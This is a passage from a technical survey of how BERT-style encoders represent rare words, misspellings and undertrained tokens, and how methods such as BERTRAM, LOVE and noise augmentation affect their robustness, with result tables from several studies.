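| Corruption | "pinacle" is a misspelling of "__" | pinnacle |

The corrupted words are frequent words in which a program has randomly inserted, deleted or swapped letters. Every acceptable answer is a single entry in BERT's vocabulary, so BERT cannot fail merely because the answer is rare or split into several tokens.

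Schick and Schütze grouped the keywords by how often they occur in a Wikipedia corpus of just under a billion words. Rare words occur fewer than 10 times, medium words 10 to 99 times, and frequent words at least 100 times. BERT was pretrained on more than three times as much text, so it had probably seen most of these words more often than they occur in this corpus.

To score an entry, they rank the model's answers by probability and find the highest-placed acceptable one. For an entry $x$ with keyword $k$, patterns $P$ and acceptable answers $T$,

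$$\mathrm{rank}(x) = \min_{p \in P}\, \min_{w \in T}\, \mathrm{rank}(p[k], w),$$

where $p[k]$ is the pattern with the keyword inserted. The final score is the mean of $1/\mathrm{rank}(x)$ over all entries. An acceptable answer in first place counts 1, one in fourth place counts 0.25, and anything below the hundredth place counts 0. Taking the best pattern keeps an awkward phrasing from hiding what the model knows about the word. It also makes the scores generous, particularly for related terms, which have about 25 acceptable answers each.

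These are BERT's scores, with the smaller model first and the larger one second:

| Relation | Rare | Medium | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.149 / 0.234 | 0.089 / 0.218 | 0.390 / 0.541 |
| Broader term | 0.276 / 0.284 | 0.327 / 0.350 | 0.416 / 0.462 |
| Related term | 0.147 / 0.174 | 0.177 / 0.210 | 0.294 / 0.337 |
| Corruption | 0.020 / 0.062 | – | – |

Both models do much better on frequent words than on rare ones. Antonym scores are lower for medium-frequency words than for rare ones, but those groups have only about 60 and 40 entries. A larger network helps surprisingly little with broader terms for rare words.

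The difficulty extends to words that few people would call rare. For related terms, keywords with up to 256 occurrences most often had their first acceptable answer in 64th place or lower. More than half of the keywords with over 256 occurrences had one in the top 16. A word that occurs 256 times in this corpus accounts for about one in every four million words.

The corruption scores are by far the worst, even though the prompt identifies the word as a misspelling. The rest of the prompt contains no clue to the answer, so BERT has to recover the word from the letters of the misspelling alone.

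### Known words as pieces of unknown ones

Nayak, Timmapathini and colleagues (2020), in *Domain adaptation challenges of BERT in tokenization and sub-word representations*, studied how BERT handles a familiar word inside an unfamiliar one. BERT's vocabulary has an entry for "saturated" as a separate word but not as part of a longer word, so the tokenizer splits "unsaturated" into "un", "sat", "ura" and "ted".

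They took the vectors from BERT's last layer, averaged them over each word's pieces, and compared words by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity of "saturated" and "unsaturated" was only 0.30. Adding a space after "un", so that "saturated" kept its own vocabulary entry, raised it to 0.81. The split therefore seems to lower the similarity more than the difference in meaning does.

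Context only partly corrected this. In the sentence "pork has saturated fat", Nayak and colleagues replaced "saturated" with the three inner pieces "sat", "ura" and "ted". The similarity between the two versions was 0.57. The nearest neighbours of the original word in the vocabulary included "bacon", "nutrition" and "cereal", while those of the pieces included "destruction", "egypt" and "erosion".

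The pattern held across vocabulary words of four to six letters. The average similarity between a word and its word-internal version was about 0.66 if the internal version had its own entry, and about 0.48 if the tokenizer had to split it. Misspellings had a similar effect. "Cabbage" was closer to "onion" (0.88) than to "cabbagee" (0.63) or "ccabbage" (0.33). Errors near the start of a word did the most harm, because the tokenizer always takes the longest matching entry from the left, so a bad first piece leads to bad splits in the rest of the word.

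Nayak and colleagues measured vectors, not task accuracy, and did no fine-tuning. The pork sentence is also an unnatural input, since word-internal pieces never follow a space in real text. But the result for "unsaturated", an ordinary word with an ordinary split, does not have this problem.

### Vectors from spelling and context

If the pieces represent a rare word badly, one remedy is to replace them with a better vector. Schick and Schütze (2019), in *Attentive Mimicking*, had proposed a way to compute one for older models, which store a single fixed vector per word. The method starts with two vectors. The form vector is the average of learned vectors for the short letter sequences in the word. The context vector averages the known vectors of words that occur around it, with more weight on sentences that resemble one another, since those are more likely to reveal the meaning. The result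 is

$$v = \alpha A\, v^{\text{context}} + (1-\alpha)\, v^{\text{form}},$$

where $A$ is a learned matrix and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the method computes from both vectors. In training, the method learns to reproduce the known vectors of frequent words from their spelling and sample sentences. It can then be used on rare words.

BERT complicates attentive mimicking because it has no single vector for a word it splits into pieces, even a fairly frequent one. For each of these words, Schick and Schütze used gradient descent to search for a single vector that affects BERT's representation of the surrounding tokens as the pieces do. These vectors scored almost the same as the pieces on WNLaMPro, so merging the pieces does not help by itself. The vectors serve only as training examples for attentive mimicking.

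Attentive mimicking raised the smaller BERT's score on rare words from 0.149 to 0.449 for antonyms, from 0.147 to 0.213 for related terms and from 0.020 to 0.254 for corruptions. The score for broader terms rose only slightly, from 0.276 to 0.300. The method lowered two of the three scores on frequent words, so Schick and Schütze recommend replacing only the vectors of rare words.

Most of the gain seems to come from spelling. On the development set, the full method scored 0.276, spelling alone 0.225 and context alone 0.133. The importance of spelling would explain the large gain for antonyms, because many rare adjectives are common words with a prefix. BERT splits "unaccessible" into "una", "cc", "ess" and "ible", whereas overlapping letter sequences keep "access" intact. Context is more useful for a word like "salsify", whose parts mean nothing. BERT completed "a salsify is a" with "cocktail"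 and "toilet", but with attentive mimicking the completions were "shrub" and "flower".

Schick and Schütze (2019), in *BERTRAM*, then used BERT itself to read the contexts, in place of an average of word vectors. They tried three designs:

- The shallow design masks the rare word in a sentence and takes BERT's vector at the gap as the context vector, which it then combines with the form vector as before.
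- The replace design puts the form vector in the gap before BERT reads the sentence.
- The add design keeps the mask symbol in the gap and puts the form vector and a colon in front of the sentence, like a dictionary entry.

| Model | Rare | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 0.112 | 0.234 |
| with attentive mimicking | 0.251 | 0.267 |
| with BERTRAM, shallow | 0.250 | 0.246 |
| with BERTRAM, replace | 0.155 | 0.216 |
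| with BERTRAM, add | 0.269 | 0.367 |
| BERT, larger | 0.143 | 0.264 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 0.270 | 0.275 |
| RoBERTa, larger, with BERTRAM, add | 0.306 | 0.323 |

The shallow design relies directly on the ability to fill a gap from context, which BERT learns in masked pretraining, but it did no better than averaging the vectors of nearby words. The replace design did worst of the three. It relies on the 10% of chosen positions where pretraining leaves the original token in place, which Schick and Schütze expected to have taught BERT to use a word's own vector when predicting that word. BERT's processing of the context was useful only in the add design, where BERT could combine the sentence with the word's spelling from the first layer on.

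The table also shows that RoBERTa scores nearly twice as high as the larger BERT on rare words. Both models were pretrained with masking, so masking cannot explain the difference. RoBERTa has a larger vocabulary and was pretrained on about ten times as much text, in which many words that are rare in the Wikipedia corpus were presumably less rare.

### Knowing a word and managing without it

A classifier can label "a fantabulous, wonderful film" as favourable from the word "wonderful", even if it has not learned what "fantabulous" means. High accuracy on text with rare words may therefore mean that the encoder represents those words well, or only that the context makes them unnecessary. Masked pretraining trains the encoder to do without missing words much more than it trains it to represent rare ones. WNLaMPro separates the two explanations by removing almost all context, but its short prompts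 are unlike the tasks engineers use encoders for.

In *BERTRAM*, Schick and Schütze therefore devised a procedure, rarification, that separates them in ordinary classification tasks:

1. They fine-tune the encoder on a dataset, with 5% of the words masked so that it learns to cope with gaps.
2. They take a test text that the classifier labels correctly and mask the word whose loss does most to reduce the probability of the right label. If the label is still right, they mask another word, up to a total of five. They discard the text if the label never changes.
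3. They replace each masked word with a rare synonym or a misspelling. A word counts as rare here if it occurs fewer than 100 times in a corpus of Wikipedia and books.

By construction, the classifier gets every remaining text right with the original words and every one wrong with mask symbols. Context alone is never enough. Accuracy with the rare words was as follows:

| Model | MNLI | AG's News (4 news topics) | DBPedia (14 categories) |
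|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 50.5% | 56.5% | 49.3% |
| BERT with attentive mimicking | 50.9% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| BERT with BERTRAM | 56.4% | 62.9% | 65.7% |
| RoBERTa | 67.3% | 63.7% | 65.5% |
| RoBERTa with BERTRAM | 70.1% | 64.6% | 71.9% |

(The BERTRAM rows keep the original pieces and add the new vector after a slash, as in "useable / usable". The test texts depend on the encoder, so BERT and RoBERTa are only loosely comparable.)

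BERT's scores are well above zero, so the pieces of a rare word carry some of its meaning. "Washables", which replaced "laundry" in one text, still begins with "wash". But the 50.5% on MNLI is not the share of words that BERT can interpret, because MNLI has only three possible answers and any change to a misclassified text may correct the answer by luck. DBPedia is better evidence because luck helps less with 14 categories. A perfect score may also be out of reach, since some of the synonyms are poor, such as "histrion" for "actor".

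Accuracy on DBPedia rose from 65.7% to 74.2% when Schick and Schütze let BERTRAM use the unlabelled test texts as additional contexts for rare words, although more than 90% of these words gained at most three sentences. This supports the view that the encoder handles rare words poorly mainly because it has seen too few examples of them.

### Vectors from spelling alone

Collecting sentences for every rare word is slow, and a new typo may not occur anywhere else. Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek (2022), in *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost*, use only a word's spelling. Their method, LOVE, is a small network that takes a word as both letters and subword pieces and produces one vector. This vector replaces the input vectors of every word that BERT's tokenizer splits, and the rest of BERT works as before.

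LOVE learns by contrastive training. For each word in BERT's vocabulary, a program makes an altered copy by swapping, dropping, inserting or replacing a letter, or by substituting a synonym. Let $u$ be LOVE's vector for the altered copy, $u^{+}$ BERT's stored vector for the original, and $u^{-}$ the vectors of other words. Training reduces

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u,\,u^{+})/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u,\,u^{+})/\tau} + \sum_{u^{-}} e^{\mathrm{sim}(u,\,u^{-})/\tau}},$$

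where sim is a similarity measure and $\tau$, which they set to 0.07, controls how strongly the closest competitors count. The loss is small when the altered copy lies near the original and far from the rest. The competitors deliberately include words that look alike but differ in meaning, such as "dispelling" for "misspelling". Without these, LOVE did worse.

The version for BERT has 16 million parameters, while BERT itself has about 110 million and needs no new pretraining. On SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences, accuracy changed as follows with the number of typing errors per sentence:

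| Errors per sentence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.5% | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.4% |
| BERT with LOVE | 91.5% | 81.4% | 78.7% | 73.6% |

With one error, LOVE cuts the relative accuracy loss from 16% to 11%. Most of the loss remains, but the improvement is large for such a small addition.

LOVE helped less with finding names in news text (the CoNLL-03 dataset). It lowered the score on clean text from 91.2 to 89.9 and improved results only when the probability of an error was 50% or more. This is probably because BERT splits many names into pieces and already handles them well using those pieces and the context, while LOVE discards the pieces. A user whose text contains few errors would be better off without LOVE on this task, although Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek describe the loss on clean text as marginal.

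LOVE's robustness comes from artificial errors introduced during its own training, a form of noise augmentation. Masked pretraining supplies the target vectors and the encoder that processes LOVE's output.

### Undertrained vocabulary entries

A token can have its own vocabulary entry but rarely appear in the pretraining data. Most recent work on such undertrained tokens concerns generative models with causal pretraining. Many of these tokens are by-products of byte-pair encoding, a common method that builds a subword vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens. For example, "includ" enters the vocabulary as a step towards "include" and "including". It stays there after those words get their own entries, although it then hardly ever occurs alone.

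In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for leftovers, vocabulary entries that are nearly always merged into longer ones and have predictable neighbours when they do occur. By this test, leftovers make up between 4% (BLOOM) and 10% (Gemma-3) of the English entries in six generative models' vocabularies. A typing error can make one appear, as when "asssembly" is split into "ass" and "sembly". When Sun and colleagues removed the leftovers from the tokenizer without retraining the model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 lost 0.82 points instead of 1.78 on 10,000 questions with errors designed to trigger them. The gain is modest, and ordinary typing errors would presumably trigger leftovers less often.

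The text used to build the tokenizer also affects which entries are undertrained. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined three generative code models. In StarCoder2, 44% of the undertrained entries were variable names or parts of them, which the paper attributes to fitting the tokenizer too closely to a few large code repositories. *MUTANT* (2025) trained small generative models with two tokenizers that shared 90% of their vocabulary. Far fewer entries were undertrained when the remaining 10% were multi-word entries instead of more subwords.

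In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every vocabulary entry of ten generative models by having the model repeat it, spell it and count its letters. On average, 14.9% of entries failed at least one test. Failing to count letters is weak evidence of undertraining, so this share probably overstates how many entries are undertrained. They then searched for a different way to split each failing entry into tokens that the model handles normally. This repaired 85% of the failures without changing the model. Their remedy is the reverse of BERTRAM and LOVE, which replace several pieces with one vector. The two approaches are compatible if performance depends on how well the model has learned the tokens it receives rather than on their number.

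The closest work on encoders is *Sticking to the Mean* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 40 text embedding models, most of them encoders. These models turn each text into one vector so that a search engine can compare texts. Chen, Wang and colleagues found 868 "sticky" tokens that, when inserted repeatedly into a sentence, pull its similarity to any other sentence towards a fixed value. About 22% of these tokens contain characters outside the English alphabet, and 7% are special symbols, including the mask symbol in some models. The sticky tokens also include several of the numbered placeholders that T5 uses for hidden spans in pretraining.

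The damage varied widely between models. For Sentence-T5, which uses T5's encoder, inserting sticky tokens lowered the score on a scientific search task from 45.8 to 26.8, while ordinary tokens lowered it only to 44.6. For E5, a model with BERT's vocabulary, the score fell only from 71.9 to 71.0. Chen, Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is too few examples of these tokens in pretraining, but their tests do not establish this, and the sticky tokens also include common words such as "human" and "carpet".

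## Typing errors in ordinary text

A misspelling is an unusual kind of rare word. The misspelled string may never have appeared in the encoder's training data, but the intended word is usually common, so the encoder has already learned its meaning and only has to map "studebt" to "student". Two studies from 2020 found that BERT did this badly. Later work has mostly examined which stage of training is best for fixing the problem.

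### The first tests of BERT

Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) were building a system that interviews job applicants over WhatsApp, where typing errors are common. In *Noisy Text Data*, they tested BERT by replacing a fixed share of the characters in three datasets with characters from neighbouring keys. IMDB and SST-2 contain film reviews to classify as favourable or unfavourable. F1 measures performance on both, and is high only if a system finds most of the items it should and adds few wrong ones. STS-B contains pairs of sentences, and its score is the correlation between BERT's similarity ratings and human ones.

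| Characters replaced | SST-2 | IMDB | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 2.5% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 7.5% | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 12.5% | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 15% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 17.5% | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 22.5% | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

These rates are per character, so the share of damaged words is much higher. Replacing 5% of characters puts an error in about 23% of five-letter words, and replacing 15% puts one in about 56%. Few people would send text with the error rates in the lower half of the table.

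Kumar and colleagues added the errors before splitting the data into training and test sets, so they also fine-tuned BERT on noisy text. The collapse is puzzling because later studies found that such fine-tuning is an effective remedy. On IMDB, where half of the reviews are positive, random guessing would give an F1 of about 0.5, and BERT scored below that at error rates of 17.5% and above. Some of the models may have failed to train properly. The first few rows are probably more reliable.

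Kumar and colleagues blame the tokenizer, which splits "natuee" (for "nature") into "nat", "ue" and "e". They tried one that splits text only at spaces, so that every misspelled word became an unknown symbol. With 10% of characters replaced, the model scored 0.41 on STS-B with this tokenizer and 0.65 with the original. It also scored lower on clean text (0.69 instead of 0.89), because many correct words have no vocabulary entry of their own. Misleading pieces seem to be better than an unknown symbol, though most of the difference in scores was already present on clean text.

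Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, studied which misspelled words affect BERT most. They ranked the words in each SST sentence by the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change to a word's vector would affect the classifier's loss. They then put errors into the words with the largest gradients, those with the smallest, or words picked at random. BERT's accuracy on clean sentences was 92.9%.

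| Errors per sentence | Most informative words | Random words | Least informative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

A single typing error in an important word lowered BERT's score by 24 points, while ten errors in unimportant words lowered it by nine. In one sentence, misspelling the key word "inspire" as "inspird" caused it to be split into "ins", "pi" and "rd". The drop was larger in question answering, where one error in the most informative word of a question reduced the share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, from 80.4% to 23.6%.

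Sun and colleagues present these typos as the accidental errors of ordinary typists, but their program tried several misspellings of each word and kept the most harmful one. This explains how accuracy could fall to 39.3%, well below guessing, even when the misspelled words were chosen at random. The table therefore overstates the damage from accidental typos, though the ranking of words should still hold.

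They also gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot errors. With five errors per sentence, the readers noticed something wrong in 41.3 of 100 sentences on average when the errors were in the least informative words, but in only 18.8 when they were in the most informative words. Errors in words such as "it" or "the" hardly affect BERT, even though they look strange to a person.

### Noise augmentation

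The usual remedy is noise augmentation, which adds similar errors to the training data. A program picks words or letters at random, applies a randomly chosen error to each, and leaves the example's label unchanged. Engineers have to choose the error rate, the mix of errors, and whether to keep a clean copy of the data alongside the noisy one.

They also have to choose whether to add noise during fine-tuning or pretraining. Adding it during fine-tuning takes little compute but has to be repeated for every task. Adding it during pretraining has to be done only once, and it exposes the encoder to errors in a much larger and more varied body of text. If masked pretraining is a good way to teach robustness, the benefit should appear when noise is added during pretraining.

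In the standard procedure, however, the encoder reads misspelled text and predicts hidden tokens of that same text. The training never pairs "stud", "eb" and "t" with "student", so the encoder can learn the connection only from their appearing where "student" would.

### Misspellings in a dialogue system

The most useful comparison of the two stages comes from Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021) at Amazon. *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise* studies the component of a dialogue system that interprets a user's request. This component performs intent classification, which assigns the whole request to a category, such as booking a flight, and slot labelling, which marks the words that give details, such as the departure city, the destination and the time of day.

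The experiments used two datasets, ATIS (questions about air travel, with 893 test requests) and SNIPS (commands to a voice assistant, with 700). In the noisy tests, 15% of the words were misspelled, using a list of mistakes that people have made. The training errors were synthetic, so a model couldn't do well merely by memorising the test misspellings. A program inserted, deleted, replaced or transposed letters in proportions taken from natural errors, and chose new letters from adjacent keys.

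Krone and colleagues compared four versions of the same BERT:

- BERT fine-tuned on clean requests;
- BERT with 9,500 more steps of masked pretraining on Wikipedia and books with 5% misspellings, then fine-tuned on clean requests;
- BERT fine-tuned on requests with 20% misspellings;
- BERT with both kinds of noisy training.

The table shows accuracy for intents and F1 for slots.

| Noise added in | ATIS intents, noisy | ATIS slots, clean | ATIS slots, noisy | SNIPS intents, noisy | SNIPS slots, clean | SNIPS slots, noisy |
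|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 97.3 | 95.6 | 87.0 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 91.2 |
| Pretraining | 97.4 | 95.6 | 86.8 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 91.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.8 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 95.3 |
| Both | 97.6 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 95.1 |

Misspellings hardly affected intent classification, since the rest of a request usually makes its purpose clear. Slot labelling suffered more because it requires a decision about each word, and BERT lost 8.6 points on ATIS and 5.1 on SNIPS. Adding noise during fine-tuning recovered 7.3 of those points on ATIS and 4.1 on SNIPS, with almost no drop in scores on clean text. Adding noise only during pretraining changed the scores by −0.2 on ATIS and +0.7 on SNIPS, and adding it at both stages gave no consistent improvement over noisy fine-tuning alone.

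The same pretrained encoder handled most of the misspellings once the labelled examples contained some. This is good evidence that ordinary masked pretraining, followed by clean fine-tuning, leaves BERT less robust than it could be. Krone and colleagues explain that the model got better at recognising the pieces of a misspelled word as a slot value, which may require little understanding of the word itself.

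The comparison is much weaker evidence that noise in pretraining is useless, because the two treatments were far from equal. The noisy pretraining lasted less than 1% of the million steps in BERT's original pretraining, and its error rate was a quarter of the rate in fine-tuning. Krone and colleagues also tried five error rates for fine-tuning and kept the one that best balanced clean and noisy scores, apparently on the test sets, but they report only one rate for pretraining. After the noisy pretraining, fine-tuning for up to 40 passes over clean requests may have erased some of what the encoder had learned, as ordinary fine-tuning seems to do with the mask symbol.

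The experiment also does not measure what masking contributed. All four versions started from a BERT pretrained with masking, which may be why they learned so quickly from noisy requests. Testing this would require applying the same noisy fine-tuning to an encoder that was pretrained differently or not at all.

*CharBERT* (2020) reports that BERT's performance falls by more than 30% on test sets with adversarial misspellings, and that further pretraining on such misspellings improves it only moderately.

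### Noise that the training data do not cover

Krone and colleagues used noisy fine-tuning against five other kinds of variation, and it worked best where the training noise closely resembled the noise in the test data. The most extreme case was text in capitals. Their version of BERT distinguishes upper from lower case, and its tokenizer breaks "WOULD" into "W", "O", "U" and "LD". When they put the SNIPS requests into capitals, intent accuracy fell from 99.0% to 23.3% and the slot score fell from 96.3 to 5.0. After fine-tuning with half of the training tokens in capitals, intent accuracy was 98.8% and the slot score was 90.0.

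Augmentation helped less where it covered fewer of the test abbreviations. The artificial abbreviations in the training data covered 74% of those in the SNIPS test set but only 40% of those in ATIS, where users write "tix" for "tickets". Augmentation brought intent accuracy on SNIPS back to its clean level, but on ATIS it raised accuracy only from 86.5% to 88.9%, compared with about 96% on clean requests. It made practically no difference for paraphrases, which change the whole sentence.

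### A larger dose of noisy pretraining

In *BERTwich*, Srivastava and Chiang tested noisy pretraining under more favorable conditions. They continued BERT's masked pretraining on about a tenth of Wikipedia, with errors in 5% of the letters, which took 2.9 days on one GPU. In some versions, they first added new layers with random parameters below BERT's twelve layers, above them, or both. The version with new layers both below and above is the "sandwich" of the title.

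Fine-tuning used two copies of SST, one clean and one with errors in up to 40% of the letters. The test was severe, with one mistyped letter in every word.

| Model | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| BERT, noisy pretraining | 56.4% | 73.6% |
| BERT with a new bottom layer, noisy pretraining | 57.1% | 74.7% |
| Sandwich, noisy pretraining | 59.7% | 73.8% |

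BERT trained on clean text was barely better than guessing. Adding noise during fine-tuning gained 14 points, adding it during pretraining gained 5, and doing both gained 22. Fine-tuning is again the more effective stage for adding noise, but here noisy pretraining also clearly helps.

The two studies can be reconciled by how much room each left for improvement. After noisy fine-tuning, the dialogue system was within about a point of its clean score, so noisy pretraining could add almost nothing. On SST with an error in every word, there was a gap of about 25 points. Srivastava and Chiang did not test further pretraining on clean text, but extra pretraining alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because noisy pretraining lowered accuracy on clean reviews from 91.0% to 88.8%.

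The new layers barely improved accuracy. The differences between the last three rows are within the margin of error when fine-tuning is noisy, so most of the benefit in English comes from the noisy text.

The results on German dialects are more mixed. Srivastava and Chiang fine-tuned a German BERT to classify requests in standard German and tested it on two dialects that were not in its training data. Adding random letter errors during fine-tuning raised accuracy from 79.9% to 95.0% on South Tyrolean and from 59.7% to as much as 90.1% on Swiss German. Adding noisy pretraining and the sandwich layers as well raised the South Tyrolean score to 97.9%, but on Swiss German every model with noisy pretraining did worse than noisy fine-tuning alone. Noisy pretraining did raise Swiss German accuracy by 13 points when the fine-tuning data was clean.

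Srivastava and Chiang (2023), in *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects*, found that fine-tuning a model on text with random character errors can prepare it for a dialect. This helps most when the task depends on surface cues and the dialect shares many words with the variety used for fine-tuning. Classifying requests may therefore be a favourable case.

### What has to change inside BERT

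To process a misspelled word, BERT has to link a sequence of pieces to a word that is a single token in its vocabulary. In *BERTwich*, Srivastava and Chiang measured how well BERT does this by comparing the vectors of each word in SST with those of its mistyped version, averaging over the pieces. In the original BERT, the cosine similarity was 0.13 after the first layer and 0.24 after the last. Noisy pretraining raised these to 0.27 and 0.54. In the sandwich model, the similarity was already 0.56 after the new bottom layer and rose to 0.70 after the new top layer.

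Srivastava and Chiang suggest that, without new layers, BERT has to relearn what "stud", "eb" and "t" mean together, which may interfere with what it has learned about each piece. In their interpretation, a new bottom layer can translate the pieces into something close to the usual vector for "student" and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The similarities fit this explanation, but higher similarity does not always bring higher accuracy. A version with two new layers on top had the highest final similarity (0.77), yet with 40% noise in fine-tuning it scored 73.1%, slightly below BERT with noisy pretraining and no new layers. Making the two vectors similar is apparently not enough for accurate classification.

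How much text would BERT need to learn the link? Srivastava and Chiang (2024), in *We're Calling an Intervention*, studied this with nine artificial varieties of English. They adapted BERT to each variety on 264, 2,641 or 26,415 sentences, and then had it fill a gap in 931 test sentences of the same variety. Filling gaps is what BERT was built for, so no new task got in the way. These are the percentages of hidden tokens that BERT predicted correctly for five of the varieties:

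| Change | "boots" or "boot" becomes | No adaptation | 264 | 2,641 | 26,415 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voiced and unvoiced consonants swapped | "poodz" | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Every letter moved one place in the alphabet | "cpput" | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| Same spelling, each letter its own token | "b", "o", "o", "t", "s" | 5.4 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 26.5 |
| Words replaced by more specific ones | "buskin" | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
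| Words replaced by their opposites | – | 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 |

(On unaltered text, BERT scored 58.8% without adaptation and 47.7% after the largest amount of it, so even 29.6% is a substantial recovery.)

With new spellings, the final tenfold increase in data brought little improvement. With new words and meanings, BERT learned almost nothing from 264 sentences and a great deal from 26,415. Srivastava and Chiang conclude that BERT can learn a new meaning for a word because it can attach the meaning to tokens, but has trouble learning that a letter has changed because it has no access to the letters inside a token. A person could work out the simple rule behind the swapped consonants from a few sentences, but BERT has to learn the result separately for each word.

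The plateau may partly reflect the method of adaptation. Srivastava and Chiang changed only the attention weights and froze everything else, including the token embeddings. Full fine-tuning might perform better. They also ran each experiment only once. The artificial varieties alter almost every word, whereas a typo in an ordinary message leaves most of the context intact.

A message with a typing error usually still contains the information needed to repair it. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, collected words that become identical if the order of their inner letters is ignored, such as "form" and "from". They masked these words in 2.6 million sentences and compared the probabilities that BERT gave to the candidates. BERT preferred the right one 96.6% of the time. So BERT can usually use context to choose between words with the same letters, but it lacks a way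 to get from a scrambled word to the short list of candidates.

Sperduti and Moreo also pretrained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia. For one, they put the inner letters of every word in alphabetical order and built a new tokenizer for the result. After 500,000 steps, this model averaged 0.675 on GLUE, compared with 0.712 for a model trained on normal text. After two million steps, it reached 0.709. An encoder can evidently learn a strange but consistent spelling almost as well as the normal one. But as they point out, "person" and "peorsn" are simply different tokens to such models, so the result isn't evidence that the models can read scrambled words as humans do. Typing errors are harder in one respect, because they don't change a word the same way each time.

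### Encoders and generative models on Bangla news

Most of these results concern BERT and English. In *Beyond Clean Text*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) compared newer models on Bangla news. The task was to find the word that names an event, such as an arrest or a flood, and assign it to one of 40 types. They tested the models on clean news text, automatic transcripts of television news, and the clean text with simulated typing errors in 10% to 40% of the words.

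The encoders included XLM-R, a multilingual model with masked pretraining, and BanglaBERT, which was pretrained with replaced-token detection. The generative models were versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, fine-tuned to write out the events as code. The table shows F1 averaged over event types, and the spelling scores are also averaged over the four error rates. "Clean" training used only news text, and "combined" training added labelled transcripts.

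| Model | Training | Clean text | Transcripts | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | Clean | 70.6 | 56.9 | 61.4 |
| XLM-R large | Combined | 71.2 | 69.3 | 62.3 |
| BanglaBERT large | Clean | 68.9 | 58.3 | 50.3 |
| BanglaBERT large | Combined | 68.8 | 69.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Clean | 57.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Combined | 65.0 | 66.4 | 61.6 |
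| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | Clean | 60.6 | 59.5 | 53.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | Combined | 65.6 | 65.4 | 59.1 |

With clean training, XLM-R lost an average of 11.4 points across the two kinds of noise and BanglaBERT lost 14.6, compared with 2.7 for Llama and 4.0 for Gemma. Sijan and colleagues conclude that generative models are markedly more robust, which is true if robustness is measured by the size of the drop. But XLM-R started so far ahead that it still had the highest score on misspelled text, which makes it a better choice than either generative model for processing misspelled Bangla. Its relative loss from spelling errors alone was 13%, not much more than Gemma's 11%.

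The comparison can't show whether masked or causal pretraining makes models more robust, because the generative models are many times larger and were trained on different text. They were also given written definitions of the event types. The scoring penalises models that write their answers out, since an event is marked wrong if its boundaries are off by a word ending.

Combined training cut XLM-R's average loss from 11.4 points to 5.3, but nearly all of the improvement was on transcripts, where the loss fell from 13.7 points to 1.8. The loss from spelling errors fell only from 9.2 to 8.8. Noisy training data thus helped mainly against the kind of noise it contained. Some of the gain may be unrelated to errors, since the models also learned the vocabulary and style of television news from the transcripts.

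Sijan and colleagues then separated errors in the event word from errors in the words around it, using the test with 40% of words damaged. The larger generative models did significantly better than the encoders when the event word was misspelled. Most of the differences disappeared when only the surrounding words were misspelled, and XLM-R often beat the smaller generative models. The encoders coped fairly well with errors around an intact event word, and had the most trouble when they had to identify a misspelled one.

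## Eight encoders with different pretraining under the same noise

The models in the Bangla comparison differed in too many ways to show what masking contributes. A fairer test would compare encoders with different pretraining on the same task under the same noise. Three Amazon researchers ran this test in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, then repeated it after giving every encoder the same further training.

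The eight encoders were BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT), ALBERT, DeBERTa, ELECTRA, XLNet and the encoder half of T5. The paper counts six pretraining paradigms among them, which overstates the differences. ALBERT differs from BERT mainly in that its layers share parameters, and the original DeBERTa mainly in how it computes attention, but both learn by predicting masked tokens, as do BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. ELECTRA is trained with replaced-token detection, XLNet with permuted language modelling, and T5 by predicting hidden spans.

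### The decay curve

The task was STS-B, the collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. An encoder turns each sentence into one vector, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors is its rating of the pair. The score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the human ones. The two main types of noise were removing each word with probability $\varepsilon$ and replacing each character with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$, for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5.

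The researchers then fitted a curve to each encoder's scores:

$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)} = A e^{-k\varepsilon} + (1 - A).$$

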